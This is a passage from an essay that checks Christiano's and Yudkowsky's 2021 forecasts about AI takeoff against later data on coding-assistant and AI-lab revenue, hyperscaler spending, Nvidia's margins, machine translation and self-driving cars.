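| Date | Christiano's path | Copilot, at $100 a subscriber | Cursor | Claude Code | Total of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 40 | 100 | Negligible | Not yet launched | 100 |
| Start of 2025 | 80 | 270 | 100 | Not yet launched | 370 |
| End of 2025 | 160 | 470 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,470 |

Even without smaller products, the total was about 15 times Christiano's figure by the end of 2025. Income grew from $10 million to $2.47 billion in four years, which is about eight doublings rather than the four Christiano had expected.

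His growth rate closely fits Copilot alone. Its paying users rose from 1 million to 4.7 million in 27 months, almost exactly doubling each year. Its income was nearly three times the forecast by the end of 2025, mainly because it started higher. The larger error came from products that didn't exist in 2021, made by companies other than OpenAI and Microsoft. Yudkowsky had expected imitators but didn't say they would overtake the original.

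### A jump or a steep exponential

Yudkowsky would have won the "anything else" bet. He would also have won an over/under bet on the three products' income if he had taken the over at any figure up to about $2.4 billion. The smooth-versus-jumpy bet is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as a single product.

Claude Code's income looks like a jump, having gone from nothing to $1 billion a year within six months of its public release. The income of coding assistants as a group looks more like an exponential whose growth rate increased. It grew just under threefold a year from late 2023 to the start of 2025, then 6.7-fold during 2025. Even in that year, Cursor's growth rate fell, as its reported income went from $100 million to $500 million to $1 billion in announcements about five months apart.

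Christiano expected most of the growth in income from translation, measured on a logarithmic scale, to come in years when income rose less than threefold. Coding assistants would fail that test, because the 6.7-fold rise in their income in 2025 accounts for almost 60% of their logarithmic growth since late 2023. He had not applied the test to coding, but the two cases are similar enough for the failure to count against his expectation of gradual commercial growth.

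Neither man gave a probability distribution, so the result has no true score in bits, but an invented example shows the likely size of the gap between them. Suppose both forecasts were bell curves on a logarithmic scale, centered on $160 million. Suppose also that Christiano gave about a two-in-three chance that the outcome would be within a factor of 4 of that figure, and Yudkowsky gave the same chance that it would be within a factor of 16. An outcome of $2.47 billion, about 15 times the central figure, would put Yudkowsky ahead by only about 1.1 bits. An outcome of exactly $160 million would have put Christiano ahead by 1 bit.

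Yudkowsky deserves some credit for naming the right industry. He wasn't sure he would bet on a big jump in income, but said that if he did, he would choose something relatively unregulated "like Codex or anime waifus". "Anime waifus" is his usual term for companion chatbots.

Christiano's forecast still fails when early 2026 figures are included. In February, Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion, so it alone was earning about as much as all three combined had a few months earlier.

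### Where the larger income was supposed to come from

Christiano and Shulman also made larger, undated claims about the AI industry's income. Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI could get "pretty seamlessly" to a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year just by redirecting the technology industry's existing research and development spending. On this view, AI companies' customers already have large technical budgets, so the companies do not have to create a market or wait for a regulator.

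Shulman made a broader case in the log in which Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about regulation. To answer Yudkowsky's point that rules would hold back AI's economic effects, Shulman went through the official breakdown of the American economy by industry and looked for places where companies could already use AI legally:

- Software was worth close to half a trillion dollars, and almost no rules covered how companies wrote it.
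- Finance was worth over a trillion dollars, with room for AI in sales and management.
- Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels were worth around a trillion dollars together. Replacing people in tasks such as taking orders and tracking stock could be worth hundreds of billions.
- In law and medicine, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and so serve more clients.

These numbers describe the size of possible markets and are not revenue forecasts for a given year. Shulman predicted that AI would probably produce "tons of economic value" before it reached broadly human level, because AI systems could make up for weaker general intelligence with advantages such as huge amounts of experience. He also expected the economic impact to accelerate, since later systems could help with their own introduction.

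Yudkowsky objected that this listed many reasons for optimism without saying how much to discount for things going wrong. He said similar reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some countries would quickly build vaccine factories and sell Covid vaccines before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of industries. He added that past growth already reflects a normal rate of stupidity, and that AI would have a large effect even after a typical discount for it.

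Christiano and colleagues had a similar exchange about GPT-3. Yudkowsky said it had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles only 99% of road situations and is therefore almost worthless economically. Cotra answered that large gains could come from work that customers never see and regulators mostly leave alone. She mentioned programmers who were starting to use Codex for routine tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that a much better Codex could matter in many parts of the economy.

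Cotra and Shulman were right about this. Coding assistants still made frequent mistakes in 2025, yet people paid billions of dollars a year for them, because a programmer can check a suggestion and discard it. No one can do that with a driverless car's decisions on a public road. Yudkowsky's comparison to driverless cars holds for products that must work without supervision, but he applied it too broadly.

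### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's year-end run-rate revenue for 2023 to 2025. The news site The Information reported OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 as $28 million. The figures for Anthropic come from the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Year | OpenAI | Growth | Anthropic | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
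| 2022 | $28 million | | Close to zero | |
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | About 70-fold | $100 million | |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | 3-fold | $1 billion | 10-fold |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | 3.3-fold | $9 billion | 9-fold |

The 70-fold figure is somewhat too high because it compares a full year's revenue with a year-end annualized rate. The two measures also differ in later years. OpenAI's full-year 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press reports, well below its annualized rate in December.

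OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $29 billion, roughly a tenth of the "few $100B/year" that Christiano had in mind. He set no deadline, so this is consistent with his claim but doesn't confirm it. He was partly wrong about where the money would come from. Friar said in October 2024 that about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions, which don't come from redirected research budgets. Anthropic fits his account better because it sells mostly to businesses and has many software developers as customers.

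Software development, which Shulman had called almost wholly unregulated, became one of the first large markets for AI. The growth rate for coding assistants also increased, as he expected of AI's impact in general. But $2.47 billion is about half a percent of the half-trillion dollars he gave for software, so most of the value he described had not appeared by the end of 2025.

Growth continued in 2026, slowing somewhat at OpenAI and accelerating at Anthropic. OpenAI said at the end of March that it was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Anthropic reported a run-rate of $14 billion in February and over $30 billion in April. The total was moving quickly toward the range Christiano named, which makes his claim look more plausible than it did at the end of 2025.

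### Whether ChatGPT had a precedent

Most of OpenAI's 70-fold growth in 2023 came from ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February.

OpenAI's revenue grew faster than the company had expected. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect $200 million of revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Its run-rate at the end of 2023 was $2 billion, ten times the revenue it had forecast for that year.

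In the comments under the first log, Christiano told Yudkowsky that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had made almost as much profit in recent years, and he offered to bet on it. Taken literally, the claim barely applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both still losing money in 2025 and chipmakers made the largest AI profits. If the claim is applied to income instead of profit, it fails for 2023, because no earlier chatbot or writing tool had earned close to $2 billion a year.

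Christiano claimed that a new product's forerunners would already be earning almost as much. A gradualist could reply that ChatGPT's area did exist before it appeared. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and ChatGPT used a close relative of models that developers could already rent. Jasper, whose writing tool ran on GPT-3, raised money at a valuation of $1.5 billion six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. These facts show that the technology had forerunners and that some investors had noticed them, but not that the forerunners were earning almost as much. The claim can be saved only by defining the area as something like "software subscriptions", and then hardly any product could count against it.

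One commenter extended Gwern's point about perplexity to income, arguing that you can't tell from a smooth trend in text prediction when a model will first earn money. Matthew Barnett answered that going from no revenue to some revenue means little, since every product does so at launch. He expected the revenue curve for models like GPT-3 to look "pretty continuous" from then on. OpenAI's income roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, which fits a continuous curve. But the 2023 rise came more than two years after the company's first sales, so the launch of a new market can't explain it.

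A better defense of Christiano is that he told Yudkowsky usefulness would rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. ChatGPT fits this well. The underlying model was only a modest advance on what OpenAI already sold, but the company released it in a free, convenient form that anyone could try. The jump was mainly in adoption, so it is weak evidence for the sudden gain in ability that Yudkowsky's account of the danger requires.

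ChatGPT also fits a remark of Yudkowsky's, but he can get little credit for it. He said, in the log where he, Christiano and Cotra looked for things to bet on, that his view implied more "weird novel profitable things", partly because few people try ideas that will sound obvious in retrospect. In the same sentence he said that it also implied fewer of them, because society allows fewer novel things to be profitable. Without a guess about which effect is stronger, the remark is consistent with both a surprise hit and a lack of surprise hits.

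### Products worth $100 billion out of nowhere

Christiano's main challenge to the pessimists was that if the world can end out of nowhere, "you should also be getting $100B/year products out of nowhere", as he told Yudkowsky. He said he would be surprised by a product worth much more than the research that produced it, although he allowed for a factor of ten in a case picked for its success. He would also be surprised by a company that spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year. He would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profit then jumped from zero to $1 billion a year.

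Christiano later said that no deep learning laboratory was close to paying for itself, and that investors were funding them in the hope of future gains. He said he would count it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if DeepMind produced a demonstration worth ten times its research costs, or even one worth about as much as everything it had spent.

ChatGPT came closer to this than anything else in the period. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and The Information reported that OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022. A year after its launch, ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's yearly income to roughly what the company had spent over its history. That is near the lower threshold Christiano set for DeepMind, but far below a hundredfold return. ChatGPT also cost a great deal to run, so its net value was smaller than its income suggests.

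No AI product earned $100 billion a year by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's annual income passed $100 million, $1 billion and about $9 billion at intervals of a year. Gradualists expect this kind of steady climb, though it was much steeper than the one Christiano sketched for Codex. The shape of the growth matters more to the argument about takeoff than his error over where income would arise, because a company that grows tenfold a year still gives competitors and governments some warning, which they would not get if a company jumped from obscurity to $100 billion.

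The absence of a $100 billion product is little evidence against Yudkowsky, however, because he never predicted one. He thought the world had built "an economy which rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness". By the end of that night, Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky's view did not predict a company coming out of nowhere with a very profitable model, so the challenge tested what Christiano thought a pessimist should believe.

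Yudkowsky's actual expectation was that income might stay low. The record counts against that more clearly, but only mildly, because he also said he could imagine AI earning a trillion dollars if it escaped regulation as Bitcoin had. His main forecast was about the whole economy, and $29 billion is a very small part of that.

### Income and value

Yudkowsky's warning that income differs from value applies to all these figures. If several companies sell similar coding assistants, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. Better technology might then add a lot of value without adding much income. ChatGPT also provides value that doesn't show up as revenue, since the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that only about 5% of its users paid.

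Income can also overstate value. Cursor buys much of its AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the money its customers pay counts as revenue twice. Companies may pay for tools that help less than they hoped, and revenue doesn't measure programmers' output. Some products sold for less than they cost to run. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Microsoft had been losing an average of more than $20 a month per Copilot user early that year.

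Yudkowsky raised the point because he feared that competition would hide a real jump and make him lose the bet. But income from coding assistants grew fastest in 2025, when competition among them was strongest, so the terms he thought might be unfair to him would have given him his best chance of winning.

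## Investment in AI and Nvidia's profit margin

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $29 billion a year. The large cloud companies, which build data centers for those two companies and for their own AI work, spent more than ten times that amount in 2025. Christiano had expected investment to far exceed income. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about this more clearly than about most near-term questions.

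### Trillions before takeoff

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano described an economy that would be pouring its resources into computing just before takeoff. Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chipmakers would expand massively, and buyers would bid up the prices of whatever the chipmakers needed. Speculators would drive up the value of AI companies, letting them put a significant fraction of world output into AI research, hardware research and new computing clusters. He estimated that the world spent about $100 billion on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research in 2021, and he guessed that the total would reach "something more like trillions". Most of this would be spent in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions by then too.

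A week later, in the log with Cotra, Christiano said he thought the research and manufacturing behind hardware and software would probably make up 10 to 20% of GDP by the time AI took over improving AI. He put the total cost of developing transformative AI, including the data centers, at around $10 trillion.

Christiano set no dates for any of this. The amounts matter because his case against sudden leaps applies only to crowded, well-funded fields. Yudkowsky asked why investment had to reach trillions, when hundreds of billions would also produce strong competition. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead would already be hard at that level, "though could still happen". He also said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

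Yudkowsky said trillions in AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought AI investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could earn huge profits that regulators could not block, and he saw few places where that could happen. He said regulation accounted for most of the cost of airplanes and medical technology, and that building houses was illegal in much of the world. AI might escape regulation as Bitcoin had, but he didn't expect it to.

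Christiano replied by listing things that AI could improve and that somebody, somewhere, would be allowed to build, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, power lines, and "computers and the 100 other things that go in datacenters". He thought some governments might refuse, but that the whole world was unlikely to.

Yudkowsky also said what would change his mind, which he rarely did. If spending on particular projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) passed $50 billion, he said, an observer should start to lean weakly toward Christiano's view. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence would favor Christiano by a factor of perhaps 20.

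### What the cloud companies spent

The best-documented part of AI investment is the capital spending (capex) of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. Capex covers buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Totals differ because some analysts count only cash payments, while others also count leased equipment and buildings.

Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* reports that hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $158 billion in 2022 to about $411 billion in 2025. Microsoft's spending more than tripled over those three years, to $83 billion, and Alphabet's nearly tripled, to $91 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds new finance leases to cash spending and puts the 2025 total for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at nearly half a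 trillion dollars. By this measure, spending had grown 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, an article on a German stock-market site, leaves out Oracle and gives $357.5 billion for 2025, up from roughly $40 billion in 2017.

Spending rose even faster in 2026. In April Goldman (2026) put the first-quarter total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $130 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter total at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of the four companies' spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion.

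Fitzgerald also tracks what the companies say they will spend in 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

*Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), from the same German site, lists Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius alongside the big four, and the eight amounts add up to $973 billion. This sum is rough because Oracle's figure is for a financial year that ends in May 2027 and SpaceX's may include spending on its rocket business.

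The companies have committed to spend much more in later years. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* counts more than $3 trillion of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, including about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion, about eight times as much as a year earlier. But the total includes unrelated items such as content licenses, and some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. Because the companies won't spend it all in one year, the total is not directly comparable to Christiano's forecast of trillions.

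### Research, construction and world output

Christiano's starting figures of $10 billion and $100 billion were for research, not capital spending. When Microsoft buys chips for a new data center, it adds to the computing clusters that Christiano mentioned alongside research. Some of those chips will be used for experiments, but others will be used to answer customers' questions or run ordinary cloud services. Part of the price of a chip also pays for the chipmaker's own research, so adding capital spending to hardware research would count some of the money twice.

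His forecast for clusters is therefore doing well, but growth in capital spending isn't enough to tell whether his forecast for research is right, because a company can build many data centers around a design that it spent comparatively little to develop. His argument against sudden leaps depends on how thoroughly people have searched for better methods, and the size of their data centers is only an indirect sign of that.

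Even the construction is a small part of the world economy. World output is well above $80 trillion a year, so the half a trillion dollars spent in 2025 was less than 0.7% of it, and the four largest companies' planned spending for 2026 is less than 1%. Including smaller buyers wouldn't change these shares much, since Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

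Christiano's 10 to 20% covered more than this share does, because it included all research and manufacturing in hardware and software, much of which already existed in 2021 and has nothing to do with the hyperscalers. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how far there is to go. A tenth of world output is more than $8 trillion, at least 16 times what the five companies spent in 2025. If their spending kept growing by 70% a year and the world economy did not grow, they would take more than five years to reach that level.

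Such growth would also need new sources of money. Epoch AI points out that if the trend continues, equipment spending will use up all the cash from these companies' operations. That had happened by late 2026. The five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November survey of fund managers by Bank of America, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Morgan Stanley, however, forecasts that the big cloud and platform companies will invest $1.6 trillion in 2027, according to *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*.

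### How far the spending favors the gradualists

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was forecasting AI to rise "to absurd levels quite fast", whereas Yudkowsky's model was consistent with it staying small. Christiano added that low growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky. By that standard, the years to 2025 favor Christiano. Growth was also fairly continuous, with spending rising by well under a factor of two each year. Christiano had said that a tenfold jump would count against him, although he set that condition for research.

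He was right about motives as well. *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* (Poleg) shows that the five companies' capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, February 2026) found that the combined revenue of AI specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic was still a fraction of the investment made on their behalf. Companies that were already rich from advertising, software and online shopping paid for AI long before it had earned the money back, whereas Yudkowsky had thought that huge profits would have to come first. Regulation did not stop these companies from building data centers.

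This counts against Yudkowsky's reasoning more than his forecast. He objected to a scenario with trillions in yearly investment and revenue, and neither had reached that level by the end of 2025. When he said that rapidly rising investment required huge profits, Christiano asked whether he meant investment above some high threshold or growth faster than the current rate. Yudkowsky didn't say, so it is unclear whether he considered investment of half a trillion dollars unlikely.

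His $50 billion marker allows a rough estimate. Suppose the evidence for Christiano is zero at $50 billion and rises by the same amount with each doubling, reaching 4.3 bits (a factor of 20) at $10 trillion. Counting all the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 as one project would give about 1.9 bits, but Yudkowsky was talking about particular AGI projects. Amazon, the biggest spender, invested about $132 billion in 2025, which would give 0.8 bits, and even that included warehouses and ordinary cloud services. On Yudkowsky's own terms, then, the spending was modest evidence for Christiano.

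Yudkowsky thought that investors could miss the path to general intelligence. He wrote that there could be a trillion dollars in what looked like AI research while the system that ended the world was "a weird prototype off to one side of that", just as the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. Companies have put a great deal of money into the main line of AI development, but even much larger sums wouldn't settle the disagreement over whether the dangerous system will come from there.

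### Nvidia against TSMC

The argument about investment led Christiano to make a forecast about Nvidia, the company that stood to gain most from that investment. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train AI. Yudkowsky had mentioned Google's AI chips, TPUs, as an example of a big jump in a competitive industry. Christiano thought TPUs were basically the same as GPUs, and probably a bit worse, but that Nvidia's lead let it charge ten times what its chips cost to make.

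Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia kept such a markup, which seemed to him a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much in the past because Nvidia sold few GPUs, especially outside gaming. Rivals had little reason to match its research budget, which was large compared with the money at stake. They would have more reason as the market grew, and Google had already caught up very quickly. He therefore expected customers to move away from GPUs eventually and the markup to shrink. Computing would get cheaper, though higher silicon costs would offset part of the saving.

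Christiano accepted that Nvidia's shares might do well in a general AI boom, but predicted that they would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky asked him to name some, and he chose TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors. Both men noticed that the choice was imperfect. A comparison of two stocks is noisy, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide the bet, and Christiano said that TSMC was "not that AI-exposed". He had also just lost a similar bet with his own money. Over the previous year he had moved his Nvidia holdings into semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet even more for the coming year.

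The forecast failed. Nvidia's shares rose much more than TSMC's between September 2021 and the end of 2025, and competition had not reduced its markup. The result held in 2026. S&P Global (2026) noted in March that the cloud companies' own chips were gaining ground, but that Nvidia and AMD still largely dominated the market. *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier.

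Christiano was right that large customers would build alternatives. Google and Amazon both design AI chips, and *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* lists Amazon's chips as an advantage because they make the company less dependent on Nvidia. But new competitors force prices down only when they can supply enough to meet demand. With spending on data centers growing 70% a year, customers could buy the rivals' chips and still want all that Nvidia could supply.

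His two forecasts were therefore in tension. He expected a boom in which buyers would bid up the price of inputs "crazily", but he also expected Nvidia, the seller of the most important input, to lose its pricing power. Both could have come true if competition had arrived well before the boom, but the boom came first. Memory and other parts became more expensive too. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta cited higher component prices as a reason for raising its 2026 spending forecast.

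The missed forecast is somewhat relevant to takeoff because gradualists rely on competition to keep any one company from getting far ahead. Nvidia kept a very valuable lead for years, even though some of the world's richest companies had strong incentives to catch up. This is evidence against the assumption that leads disappear quickly when a lot of money is at stake. It is much weaker evidence against smooth progress, because a leading company can improve its products steadily without anyone overtaking it. A high markup also isn't a reliable measure of a technical lead, since scarcity can raise markups too.

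Christiano gave no probability, and his penalty for the error depends on how sure he was. If he had put 65% on Nvidia falling behind TSMC, he would score about half a bit worse than someone who gave even odds. Yudkowsky gets no credit for Christiano's miss because he said he didn't have a counter-prediction.

The next day, Yudkowsky observed that TSMC had an advantage its competitors didn't share, as Intel had before it, and that this happens even when rivals are investing billions. This general description fits Nvidia well, but he didn't apply it to Nvidia or predict that any company's lead would last.

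## Translation, self-driving cars and companion chatbots by 2024

On 4 November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky turned to products people could try for themselves, which are more direct evidence of what AI can do than spending and stock prices. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if 2022 to 2024 looked exactly like Christiano's median predictions, and Christiano offered to give his median for any question about 2024. Yudkowsky chose machine translation, Tesla and Waymo. They added companion chatbots in the comments later that month.

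Christiano answered within minutes and warned that his forecasts would be easy to beat because he wasn't thinking hard about them. He also didn't expect to win by much, since he thought Yudkowsky would lose "like 10-20% each time" if he spread his probability more widely. That is 0.15 to 0.3 bits per question, so five clear wins would put Christiano ahead by at most 1.6 bits.

### How good translation became

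Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that real-time text translation would be about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person listening and typing a translation as fast as possible. He thought speech would probably work too, with longer delays and higher costs. He didn't expect ordinary video-calling services to include translation, because it would be too awkward to use.

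Text translation reached this standard for widely spoken languages, and general language models did it better than dedicated translation engines. The best evidence comes from the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). According to *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025), most of the 28 systems entered in 2024 were already built on large language models. Researchers at Google and the translation company Unbabel extended the 2024 test to 55 languages. Slator's *Google, Unbabel Expand Key AI Translation Benchmark to 55 Languages with WMT24++* reports that OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 beat Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator in every one.

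That comparison relied on automatic scores, which can mislead. In the 2025 contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the best systems. The judges still confirmed the broader result. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 language pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task.

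The 2025 contest also compared machine translations with human ones, which were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, although the organizers had deliberately chosen harder texts. Christiano's imaginary typist has no time to revise and so should be easier to beat than a translator working at an ordinary pace. *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* points out that earlier claims that machines had matched human translators were discredited because judges saw single sentences out of context. The 2025 contest used whole documents, so that objection is weaker here. The best systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

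Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, so its results don't show exactly what was possible in 2024. But 2024 models were already good enough for Yudkowsky and his artist to discuss a commission in writing.

Speech translation was less reliable, as Christiano expected. In January 2024, Samsung began selling phones that translate calls as people talk. In May, OpenAI demonstrated a new ChatGPT voice mode by having it interpret a conversation between an English speaker and an Italian speaker, and paying users received it in September. People had to wait for each translation with these tools, so conversation was possible but not quite seamless. Kocmi and colleagues found that speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts.

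Christiano underestimated translation in video calls. By 2024 Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams all offered translated captions, although often only on more expensive plans. Skype had offered live translation since the mid-2010s. His forecast holds up better for translated speech. Microsoft announced a voice interpreter for Teams in November 2024, and Google brought speech translation to Meet in May 2025.

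### What translation cost and who sold it

Christiano guessed that translation of this quality would cost about $0.01 a word, that Google would have a fairly large lead, and that most translation would be a free extra in other products. He estimated total revenue at tens of millions of dollars a year.

Christiano's original price of $0.01 a word was far too high. In 2021 Google already charged software developers $20 per million characters for translation, or about $0.00012 a word. Later in the conversation Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky also had about $0.01 a word in mind, and Yudkowsky said yes, if that was around GPT-3's price. Christiano replied that GPT-3 was much cheaper, at about 10,000 words per dollar ($0.0001 a word), and that he was happy to use a price like that instead. By late 2024 a developer could have GPT-4o translate a document for roughly $0.00002 a word, a fifth of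 the revised price and one five-hundredth of the original.

His revenue forecast was too low. Investors valued DeepL, a German company that sells little besides translation, at $2 billion in May 2024, and outside estimates put its revenue for that year at about $185 million. Industry revenue must have been higher, since Google and Microsoft also sell translation to businesses. He was right about free translation. Consumers paid nothing for Google Translate or for basic use of the chatbots that translated better.

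Whether Google had a large lead depends on the year and the measure. It had by far the best-known free translator, but according to Slator, the three leading language models of 2024 translated almost equally well. Google was clearly ahead in the 2025 contest. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would have a broader distribution over which company made the best product, and a broad distribution scores slightly better when three companies tie. But Yudkowsky himself gave no list of likely winners, so this counts very little in his favor.

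Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 must understand text well enough to produce very good translations, if someone knew how to make it use that knowledge. That was a good description of what happened. Christiano's method also began with a large language model, which would then be trained further on translated sentences and finally on a smaller set of high-quality examples. Many entrants in the 2025 contest used some version of this method, but a general-purpose model won. Both men had identified the right starting point, and Yudkowsky was somewhat closer on how much the general model could do by itself.

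He was less accurate about how long people might overlook it. He imagined perhaps 300 programmers worldwide, most of them making tiny improvements to existing methods, and said that people can fail to notice an opportunity like this for arbitrarily long. Language model developers took the opportunity after about three years, largely as a by-product of improving their models generally.

The two men agreed on the economics. Yudkowsky expected machine translation to create huge value but little profit, because companies would compete the profit away or offer the service for free. In September, when he and Christiano first debated takeoff, he had also written that flawless translation could come years before artificial general intelligence without bringing down the barriers to trade and migration, since many of those are legal. Nothing up to 2025 contradicted these predictions, but a gradualist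 could have made them too.

### The value of machine translation

In the comments, Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year in 2021 and that its value would grow "more like 2x/year than 10x/year". At 2x a year, it would reach $800 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025. Revenue in the tens of millions fits these figures only if sellers capture a small share of the value and users keep the rest, as he and Yudkowsky both expected.

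Christiano's starting figure looks much too low. Google said in 2016 that it was translating more than 100 billion words a day for users. At Google's price for developers, that volume would have cost about $4.4 billion a year. Most people wouldn't pay that price to read a menu or a stranger's post, so the true value could be much lower, but it would have to be over 40 times lower to match his figure.

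The growth rate is harder to check, because nobody publishes yearly figures for the value of translation. DeepL's valuation rose from $1 billion in January 2023 to $2 billion in May 2024, which is closer to Christiano's path than to tenfold growth. But a valuation reflects investors' expectations of future growth as well as current use.

Christiano gave only about a 60% chance that most of translation's logarithmic growth would come in years when it grew less than threefold, a test that coding assistants failed. The coding assistants' failure should therefore count less against him than if he had been nearly certain.

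Yudkowsky said his model permitted large jumps in the adoption of translation. Ordinary people started using chatbots for translation very quickly after 2022, but many already had Google Translate, so it is unclear how much additional translation this produced. Christiano had warned that counts of words and users depend heavily on definitions. The evidence slightly favors him, because there is no sign of tenfold yearly growth.

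### Tesla and Waymo

For self-driving cars, Christiano gave actual probabilities. Yudkowsky had asked whether Tesla would "crack self-driving cars" and become a $3 trillion company, or whether Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, would beat it. Christiano replied with a set of linked forecasts:

- There was a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024.
- If it did, its market value would probably exceed $3 trillion, and there was a two-in-three chance that Waymo would also have rolled out to a lot of cities.
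- If it didn't, there was a 10% chance that Waymo would have rolled out to about half of big American cities.

He didn't define full self-driving. Tesla was already selling a product by that name in 2021, so selling one can't count as success. A reasonable standard is that a customer's Tesla can make ordinary journeys without anyone watching the road. Tesla had not met that standard by the end of 2024. That year the company renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and drivers still had to pay attention and be ready to take over.

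Tesla hadn't met the standard by the end of 2025 either. It opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. It began testing empty cars there in December and carried its first passengers without a monitor in January 2026. Customers' own cars still needed a driver to supervise them.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast like this one. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For Tesla, Christiano's score is:

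(1/3 − 0)² ≈ 0.11

Success would have given him 0.44. If one in three was the right probability, his expected score was 0.22, and he did better than that because the likelier outcome occurred. His forecast still held up better than that of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who told investors in January 2021 that he expected the cars to drive more reliably than people that year. A forecaster who put 90% on success by 2024 would have scored 0.81.

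Waymo was much further along. At the end of 2024 anyone could hire one of its driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and it was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Only Los Angeles and Phoenix are among the ten largest US cities, so Waymo was well short of half the big cities. Christiano's 10% forecast scores 0.01. His forecasts about what would follow from a Tesla success don't count, because Tesla didn't succeed. Tesla was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of 2024.

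Together, his figures imply these probabilities for the four possible combinations:

| | Waymo widely available | Waymo not widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla has full self-driving | 22% | 11% |
| Tesla does not | 7% | 60% |

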